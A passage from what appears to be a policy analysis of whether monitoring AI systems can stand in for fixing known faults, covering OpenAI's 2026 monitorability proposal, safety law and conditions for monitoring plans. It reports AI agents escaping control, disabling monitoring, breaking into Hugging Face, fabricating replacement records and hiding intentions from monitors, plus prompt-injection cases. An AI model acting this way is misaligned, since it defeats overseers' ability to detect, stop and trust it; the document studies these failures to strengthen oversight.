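The claim that defeating human overseers would lead to a permanent catastrophe also needs evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and may adapt even to extreme disruption, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Someone predicting permanent disempowerment has less to explain, because people could survive and still lose control.

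Under the rule $x < b/W$, if $W$ is the whole future of humanity, even a tiny $x$ outweighs almost any benefit from running a system a year earlier. But if nobody can estimate $x$, anyone can use a large enough $W$ to forbid almost any technology. Supporters of a halt therefore need reasons to think $x$ is appreciable, and developers who want to continue need reasons to think it is negligible. A record of monitoring weaker models provides limited support for either claim.

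### Which disagreements are factual

Bloomfield and Rushby, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the developers disagree largely about facts, some of which are hard to establish. Independent testers could measure whether monitors keep pace with new models by running the same varied set of staged failures on each one and comparing recall across generations. Apollo's work on detectability should provide some of this evidence, unless the models recognise the tests.

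Red-teaming can partly answer whether barriers can contain a capable agent while leaving it useful. It would support Bloomfield and Rushby if red teams repeatedly failed to break well-designed barriers, and Yudkowsky and Soares if testing revealed new ways out with every model. Tests on today's models can't settle what a much more capable one could do, so this evidence will always need some extrapolation.

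Whether that extrapolation is reliable is a factual question. Gradual development would deserve more trust if developers could publish accurate forecasts of each new model's abilities and failures, but the record is discouraging. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky comments that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's training curve, and Pachocki has conceded much the same.

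Better monitoring data would not settle how much risk of permanent loss is acceptable, or who may accept it for everyone else, because these are not factual questions. But Bloomfield and Rushby are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on the required standard than they first appear. They would demand massive assurance against a real existential threat, and they doubt that protections inside a model can supply it. The two pairs disagree mainly about how near the threat is and whether safeguards outside the model could protect against it.

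### OpenAI's proposed check on monitorability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show they can monitor their models before making them much more capable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested a common way to measure when a model is approaching a limit. A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, proposed a broader set of shared standards.

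*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text of $N$ tokens the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i .$$

Lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 45% at 0.8. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

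OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers promise not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example of such a milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

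The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants to continue, which suits a high-stakes setting. It also doesn't require anyone to predict which dangerous ability will appear next. Common limits would make caution easier, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI now goes beyond arguing for layered safeguards and better monitors. Mint quotes the company's warning that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", which is much closer to what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

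Most of what the check needs to work is still undefined. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia, citing Reuters, reports that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. According to InfoCom, the later post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

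Perplexity is also an incomplete trigger. Mowshowitz points out that it measures only pretraining, and that scores depend on the data and on how each developer divides text into tokens. PYMNTS reports a similar objection from Microsoft's AI chief, that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's own graph, although they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity alone could have missed that shift and any new faults it brought. Pachocki has not named his "other measurements", so nobody can tell whether they would have caught it.

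The pass mark for monitorability matters as much as the trigger. Suppose the standard requires a model's reasoning to reveal its intention in 90% of staged failures, and a model achieves 95%. That could be good enough for an agent whose errors people can correct, but it would be far too weak for one whose failures could be permanent, because the other 5% might be the cases where the model had most reason to conceal its intention. A developer could test how openly a model usually reasons, or whether it can hide its reasoning when it has an incentive to do so. The proposal doesn't specify which test it would require.

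A compulsory check could even make models harder to monitor. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to train models to pass it, which would spread the problem of training against a monitor across the industry. Outside assessors could keep their test cases secret, but they would also have to limit how many times a developer can try. If an unmonitorable model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits twenty such models has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

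## What do laws and safety standards accept in place of a fix?

Long before OpenAI proposed its check on monitorability, regulators had to decide when a business may leave a known hazard in place. Many start from an order of preference that engineers developed for machines and factories.

### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100, an international standard for machine safety, gives designers three steps. They first remove the hazard, or reduce the risk, through the machine's design. They then put guards and protective devices around any remaining hazard. Finally, they tell users about the remaining risk through signals, markings and instructions. In an earlier edition, ISO (2003) explained that safety features built into a machine are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards may fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions.

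The *hierarchy of controls*, which US officials recommend for workplaces, ranks five types of control from most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls such as guards, administrative controls such as procedures and training, and personal protective equipment. The first three are more effective because they don't need much human interaction to work, according to *Hierarchy of Controls* by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

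Most of these levels apply to the browser agent that read a stranger's email and resigned on its user's behalf. Elimination would mean using a model that never obeys strangers' text, and substitution would mean using an ordinary out-of-office program instead. An engineering control would block mail to anyone outside a fixed list. An administrative control would be telling users to check every draft.

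Monitoring's place in the hierarchy depends on what happens after detection. ISO (2010) puts interlocks and protective devices under safeguarding, the second step, and signals under information for use, the third. A light beam that stops a press when a hand crosses it is a protective device, while a lamp that signals the operator to stop the press is only a signal. The standard is about machines, but by inference, a monitor that can stop an agent automatically through OpenAI's Control Room belongs on the second step, and one that only pages an engineer belongs nearer the third. A monitor can't belong on the first step, because it leaves the fault in place.

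An archived edition of *Hierarchy of Controls* notes that elimination and substitution may be cheap while a process is still being designed, but are often the hardest controls to add later. The operator of a finished AI model usually faces that later difficulty. It can excuse the operator from eliminating the hazard, but not from the block on outgoing mail.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

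Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the same order for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Where appropriate, it must then add measures to control the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give information, and training where appropriate, to the organisations that use the system. Even if the provider proves that no fix exists, the residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

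High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in products such as machinery and lifts. The CV-scoring model in David C's example would normally count as high-risk. Its provider couldn't rely on a monitor for suspicious approvals if a design change, such as removing invisible text before the model reads a CV, would prevent many of them. A general-purpose browser agent with the same fault is not automatically high-risk.

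The phrase about technical feasibility doesn't mention cost, which suggests that a provider can't choose monitoring just because a redesign is expensive. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, so a provider could argue that an extremely expensive redesign is not reasonable. Courts haven't settled this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

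The Act also requires providers to monitor a high-risk system after sale, by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. If they have reason to think it breaks the rules, they must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Organisations that use the system must monitor it too. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if somebody has died. Under these rules, a responder in the position of OpenAI's on-call staff in June would find it much harder to defend seeing signs of trouble and letting the run continue.

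They would not have covered that run, however, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that in July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

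Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had separate duties since August 2025. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks (broadly, risks of large-scale harm) acceptable. They also agree to keep monitoring the model after release, and to restrict or withdraw it if necessary when the risks stop being acceptable.

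The code sets deadlines for a developer's first report on a serious incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring may not have to report an incident until weeks after it happens.

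OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the code. The company will not deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless it adds enough safeguards. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Staff could use such a condition as a stop rule, as they did in September when a model in training reached the internet.

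OpenAI comes close to proposing monitoring as the main protection against harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model in influence campaigns. It thinks many of these risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release. This is understandable, because a single misleading post can look ordinary until someone sees the whole campaign. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

At the highest of the three tiers for loss of control in OpenAI's framework, a model is so stealthy that monitoring it and its reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI would contradict its own description of such a model if it relied on monitoring alone. It also calls most of these tiers exploratory. The framework applies only "in some cases" to models used solely inside the company.

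### What is "reasonably practicable" in Britain

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their workers, and other people affected by their business, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes mainly from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a fatal accident in a mine. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. An employer may refuse a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and the employer must prove this.

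Suppose an AI-guided forklift sometimes fails to notice a crouching worker. With a monitor in place, the remaining injuries cause harm worth £100,000 a year, and a better sensor would prevent nearly all of them. If the sensor costs £80,000 a year, the employer should clearly buy it. If it costs £200,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British test would probably still require it, because a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. At £10 million a year, the employer could probably refuse. The law doesn't set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

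An employer therefore can't reject a fix simply because it is expensive or because monitoring is cheaper. But monitoring can reduce the benefit of the fix. If the forklifts would cause £200,000 of harm a year without a monitor, a monitor that prevents half of that harm also halves the benefit of the sensor. A good enough monitor could make the sensor's cost grossly disproportionate to its remaining benefit. If the employer overstates the monitor's recall, the cost can look grossly disproportionate when it isn't, and workers are left in danger.

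When no fix exists, the employer must still take other reasonably practicable precautions, such as keeping people out of the forklifts' aisles. Some risks are also unacceptable whatever the benefit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, suggested limiting the yearly risk of death to about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The Act concerns people's health and safety, so it wouldn't cover an AI agent that empties a bank account.

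*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, says there are no generally agreed norms for good practice in AI. Companies usually show that a system is safe by following recognised standards. Without such standards, they have to argue from first principles. The guidance recommends precaution where the consequences are uncertain and could be severe. An employer relying on a monitor would therefore have to defend the monitor's performance directly.

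### US vehicle law

Vehicle manufacturers in the United States have less room to argue about cost. Under federal law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the government and the owners, then, at no charge, repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price minus depreciation. A software update can count as a repair, as in Waymo's 2025 recall of its driverless taxis over their behaviour around school buses.

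The manufacturer still has this duty if the defect is hard to repair. If it can't repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price. Taking more than 60 days after receiving the vehicle normally counts as too long. Closer monitoring is not a listed remedy, though a manufacturer might argue that software which detects the defect and stops the car safely is a repair.

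The law leaves room for monitoring as a temporary measure before a repair. Dealers can't sell a new vehicle with an open recall, but owners can usually keep driving theirs while they wait for the repair. The duty to fix covers only defects that create an unreasonable risk, and a driving system that occasionally makes a mistake is not necessarily defective. Manufacturers and regulators can disagree for a long time about whether a fault meets that standard.

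### US laws on frontier models

No comparable duty to repair applies to the most capable AI models. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly rely on disclosure, incident reports and audits.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over \$1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers largely choose their own safeguards, so they could choose monitoring instead of a fix. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to \$1 million per violation.

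The reporting duty also leaves gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the duty to report a similar event could depend on whether the agents' behaviour meets the test for deception.

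Fortune reported in February 2026 that, within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating the Act with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. A law that holds companies to their own frameworks can catch a company that doesn't carry out the monitoring it promised, but it can't easily catch one that promises too little.

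New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a developer might have had to show that its monitoring made the risk reasonable. The negotiated law omits the rule and follows California's approach much more closely.

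At the federal level, major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of its assessors, METR, will examine monitoring and alignment, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's assessment could reveal a weak monitor before it fails. But the accord is nonbinding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes, so a bad assessment would not legally oblige a company to stop.

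### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under older and more general laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that it promised constant oversight of its experiments but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

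The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and also alleges that OpenAI's models don't behave predictably. Both can be true, because a developer can foresee that a known fault will cause failures without being able to predict each one. If the court accepts this reasoning, being unable to predict a particular failure will be a poor defence.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. This resembles the decision rule for continued operation, with harm to outsiders included in $H$, the harm per failure. The state wants the court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of \$2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the 80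 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total \$400,000. A court could count violations very differently, but the ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that studies the limits of its monitors therefore creates evidence that it knew about them. This gives companies a reason to act on such research, but it could also tempt them to publish less of it.

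OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Both sides have compared AI to cars, whose manufacturers have to remedy defects as well as provide safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that companies must not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy", according to NPR. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki compared AI safeguards to seat belts and better roads, which made driving safer without stopping it.

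No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the filing, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, from about a week later, describes no further step in court. Even a win for California might not settle whether monitoring can replace a fix, because the state alleges that OpenAI lacked both adequate safeguards and adequate monitoring.

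### Would a monitoring-only plan comply?

The answers below are inferences from the rules, not rulings by courts or regulators. They assume the monitor works as well as the operator claims.

| Rules | A workable fix exists | No fix is known |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 and the hierarchy of controls | No | Only if no guard or other containment is workable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably not | Possibly, if no further control is appropriate and the residual risk is acceptable |
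| EU code for general-purpose models | Possibly, if the residual risk is acceptable | Possibly, on the same condition |
| British health and safety law | Only if the fix is grossly disproportionate | Possibly, if no other precaution is reasonably practicable and the risk is tolerable |
| US vehicle law, for a safety defect | No, except while owners wait for the remedy | No, the manufacturer must replace or refund |
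| California's frontier law and New York's from 2027 | Probably, if the developer discloses and follows the plan | Probably, on the same condition |
| White House accord | Probably, and it is not binding | Probably, and it is not binding |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Unsettled | Unsettled |

A plan can therefore be lawful for a frontier model when a similar plan would be unlawful for a car. Regulators may have good reasons to treat a new technology differently, including uncertainty about what to require. But where they have deliberately accepted monitoring of a known hazard, as in Norway's building rule for unstable slopes and the FDA's former clozapine programme, they set conditions specific to that hazard. The US frontier laws let the developer set most such conditions.

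## What must a plan that rests on monitoring contain?

Where the law lets an operator set its own conditions for running a faulty system, somebody still has to judge whether those conditions are good enough. The evidence so far supports eleven conditions, which a hypothetical retailer can illustrate. Its AI customer-service agent reads messages from the public, looks up orders and pays refunds, and is known to be vulnerable to prompt injection.

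### Knowing what to look for

The operator first has to name the fault and its precursor. "Misaligned behaviour" is too vague to test, but it is clear whether a monitor has flagged or missed a refund request for an account that didn't pay for the order. The evidence that the precursor comes before the fault is a file of past failures, with the first visible sign marked in each or its absence noted. Even if all 20 failures in a file had a precursor, the true share of failures with one could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

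Full coverage matters because an attacker can choose a route that nobody watches. The retailer can check coverage by comparing two independent counts, the conversations on its AI supplier's bill and the conversations its monitor read. If the bill shows 1,000,000 and the monitor read 980,000, somebody must find the other 20,000. They may be harmless, or they may all have arrived through one channel that the monitor doesn't read.

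The operator also needs to measure recall on realistic failures, because a monitor may catch only the cases its builders anticipated. People who didn't build the monitor should stage these failures and report recall for each route of attack. Suppose they stage 300 attacks and the monitor catches 285, or 95%. If 30 of the attacks arrived in attachments and all 15 misses were among them, recall on attachments is only 50%, and attackers will soon use attachments almost exclusively. The testers should also report the false-positive rate at the same setting, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall.

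### Stopping in time

The operator has to respond before the harm occurs, so it should compare its slowest responses with the shortest lead times. Replaying a recorded incident gives some idea of the lead time. In the Hugging Face replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, so even the slow manual stop of September would have been fast enough.

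But in June, staff saw an alert and let the run continue, so speed was not the problem. Drills should therefore include ambiguous cases, take place at night as well as during the day, and end with an actual stop. The staff on duty shouldn't know that they are in a drill.

A written stop rule makes it harder to argue for one more hour of operation. Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert, whoever wants to continue has to justify it, but somebody still has to be there to pause the work. The retailer's software should stop the agent automatically if nobody answers an alert or if the monitor fails. To test this, staff can ignore an alert, then disconnect the monitor, and check that the agent stops both times.

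The plan must limit total losses as well as the loss from each failure, because even a good monitor misses some failures. If the agent can pay at most \$200 per refund, an attacker who finds wording that the monitor doesn't recognise can still send it a thousand times and take \$200,000. A limit of \$2,000 a day on refunds to new accounts would cap the daily loss whatever the monitor missed. An engineer with the agent's permissions should try to exceed both limits.

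### Keeping the plan valid

Old test results may not apply to a new model. The retailer should repeat its tests after every change to the model, the monitor, or the agent's instructions or tools, and record which versions each result covers. If a supplier updates the model without notice, the agent should stop until somebody has tested the new version.

Investigators need records that the agent can't change. OpenAI's auditing agents found models that fabricated replacement records, so a log that the agent can edit is poor evidence of what it did. Write-once storage accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. The operator can test it by trying to delete an entry with the agent's permissions.

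The operator should also set the conditions for restarting before it has to stop, because the pressure to resume is greatest while the system is off. Requiring staff only to fix known weaknesses is not enough, as OpenAI's restart in July showed. A stronger condition would require staff to find the cause, have red-teamers search for other routes, and get approval from somebody whose targets don't depend on a quick restart.

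The plan needs an expiry date so that it doesn't go from temporary to permanent by default. The operator has to tie that date to work on a fix, with named people, a budget and deadlines for results. When the plan expires, the agent should stop or lose its riskiest permissions unless the operator can justify a new plan with new evidence.

The remaining condition is outside verification, because the operator produces all this evidence and gains by keeping the system running.

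### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, during its training pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's guidelines meet several of the conditions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they call for live monitoring with high recall, alerts to a person on call, an automatic pause before a run causes harm, and tamper-proof transcripts. OpenAI also recommends using versions of the model from the training run to attack the barriers around the model. The guidelines ask developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. They also advise against showing automated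 graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, to avoid training the model to hide its intentions from a monitor.

The guidelines also cover the people who decide. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists dissents written as pre-mortems, in which people assume that a project has failed and explain why. If a dissent is in writing, nobody can later claim there was no warning. He also lists approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom has a veto if all three must approve. But all three are senior managers at the same company and would probably read the same documents, so they may make the same mistake. Mowshowitz would add the board and technical staff.

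OpenAI partly enforces the guidelines through software. Raj reports that every research job that runs an agent must be linked to an approved safety case in Control Room. This can stop a researcher from running an agent without a safety case, but it can't check whether the case is any good.

The largest gap in the guidelines is their scope. The Indian Express reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, so they would not apply to the retailer's agent. Neither The Indian Express nor Mowshowitz mentions a minimum recall, a required margin between response time and lead time, or an expiry date. "High recall" could mean 80% or 99.9%. In the worked example of ten failures a month, 80% recall would miss two precursors a month, while 99.9% would miss almost none.

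### Deriving monitors from a safety case

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023), from the University of York, describes a method for deciding what to monitor. The method starts with the safety case that engineers write before a system enters service. Some of the predictions and assumptions the case rests on may turn out to be false or become false later, so the engineers ask what could happen in operation to undermine each part. They write down each such challenge and the counter-evidence that would support it. They then specify what to monitor, how to judge it, and the trigger at which it counts as counter-evidence.

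Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give the example of a self-driving car whose safety case claims that it detects pedestrians reliably enough. The obvious challenge to this claim is that the car may perform worse on the road than in tests, so the operator monitors missed pedestrians across the fleet. The trigger is a rate of misses per thousand miles 10% above the test result. Other triggers include an unapproved version of the software, a camera that has gone six months without calibration, and images unlike those in the tests.

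When the operator reaches a trigger, it works out which parts of the safety case are affected. It must then either rebut the counter-evidence or act, for example by lowering the cars' speed, avoiding certain places or grounding the fleet. Until it resolves the problem, the top of the safety case must state any new limits on use.

For the retailer, the claim could be that the agent pays refunds only to customers' own accounts. The challenge is that somebody has found a way around that restriction, and the trigger could be a single refund to an unknown account. The method gives the retailer a named fault, a reason for each monitor and an automatic prompt for new tests when the software changes. It also helps reveal assumptions that nobody is monitoring.

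The method is less helpful for judging whether a monitor works. To count the pedestrians that a car failed to detect, the operator needs another way to detect them, which may also miss some. If misses occur independently, the fleet must cover enough miles to expect about 270 of them before the probability that chance alone sets off the 10% trigger falls below 5%. The trigger also concerns a trend across the fleet, so it can't warn a particular car in time to brake. The operator still has to compare lead time with response time. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrated the method with simplified examples and left further evaluation, including case studies by independent engineers, to later work.

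### Safety cases that begin too late

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, another group at York (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI uses the name without following enough of the practice. They object that this work concentrates on the decision to release a model. The safety argument for an aircraft engine rests on careful decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of it. In a typical frontier safety case, the developer argues that a model is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour at the end of development and found none.

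Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for using evidence to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without explaining why that evidence is enough. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it relied on a year without alerts from a monitor of unknown recall.

Feakins and colleagues think the field as a whole has said too little about the whole life of a system, though they acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss it briefly. This criticism is somewhat hard on the earlier work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts design and training as development.

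OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism because they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues also oppose writing a separate safety case for each stage, since a decision in one stage can create a hazard in another. OpenAI said in November that it reviews both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. These reviews could connect the stages if reviewers use evidence from earlier stages.

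Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that people fill in to justify a decision they have already made. They describe a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The York method and OpenAI's pre-mortems also reduce the danger of paper safety by making people look for reasons the case might be wrong.

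The retailer can't work out from a critique of method what recall its monitor needs. It would also find it hard to meet the demand for evidence from the system's whole life, because it buys its model from another company. It can describe how it designed the agent, but it depends on the supplier for evidence about training.

### Who checks the operator?

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. According to ITPro, these assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is far more access than most outside testers get, but the terms vary between assessors and leave OpenAI with considerable control.

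Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, although several of the failures in 2026 involved such models. But Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control over its report, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

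In September, Altman promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says it does not have this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

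According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Readers will at least know where the evidence is incomplete.

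These limits matter more for some links in the chain from precursor to stop than for others. Assessors can measure recall without access to Slack if they have the model, the monitor and a secret set of staged failures. But they also need to know what people do after an alert, and an outsider would probably learn about a decision like the one on 27 June only from internal messages, incident notes or the people involved.

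Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and could weaken outside scrutiny. OpenAI says the three broke rules on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but either way employees need clear rules about what they may tell an assessor.

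Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, who took part, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The new assessments last longer, but Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It may help them find a fix, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than independent evaluation.

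The assessment that a monitoring-only plan needs most is still uncertain. METR recently tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a broader test but haven't settled its scope. A plan built on a stop rule also needs someone to check whether staff obey the rule, but Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

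### Does monitoring delay the repair?

Even a well-run monitor can make a repair seem less urgent. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this can happen. It examines the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had inspected boosters from earlier flights and knew that gas sometimes damaged the seals.

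Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers analysed this damage and judged it acceptable, rather than simply ignoring it or breaking the rules. They flew again, until they came to expect damage that had once surprised them. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers were already working on a better joint, but the flights continued. All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned safely, but at 95% confidence that record was compatible with losing up to 12% of flights.

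OpenAI's decisions in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in look similar, because work continued or soon resumed after each warning sign. A monitor can make people more likely to carry on after a warning, because each failure it catches ends harmlessly and makes the next one seem less alarming.

The York method could have the same effect if operators use it carelessly. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow an operator to rebut a trigger by arguing that no serious incident followed, or that the conditions were unusual and unlikely to recur. That can be reasonable for one event, but shuttle engineers could have made the same argument about several damaged seals. An operator should therefore limit the number of rebuttals, or require someone outside the team to approve each one.

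Developers can reply that they learn what to repair from observed failures, and there is good evidence that this can happen. OpenAI used the failures of its long-running model to retrain it, and identified a partial fix by studying the Hugging Face incident. Its September pause also shows that a company can become less tolerant of a fault as it learns more. But this evidence comes from OpenAI's own accounts, and it doesn't show that monitoring led to repairs sooner than a shutdown would have.

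Vaughan's evidence is also limited, because a detailed study of one organisation can explain how people came to accept a fault but not how often this happens elsewhere. The two positions are compatible. Inspections of the shuttle's boosters gave engineers information they needed for a repair, but nothing required NASA to stop flying until they had made it. The expiry date in a monitoring plan is meant to create that requirement.

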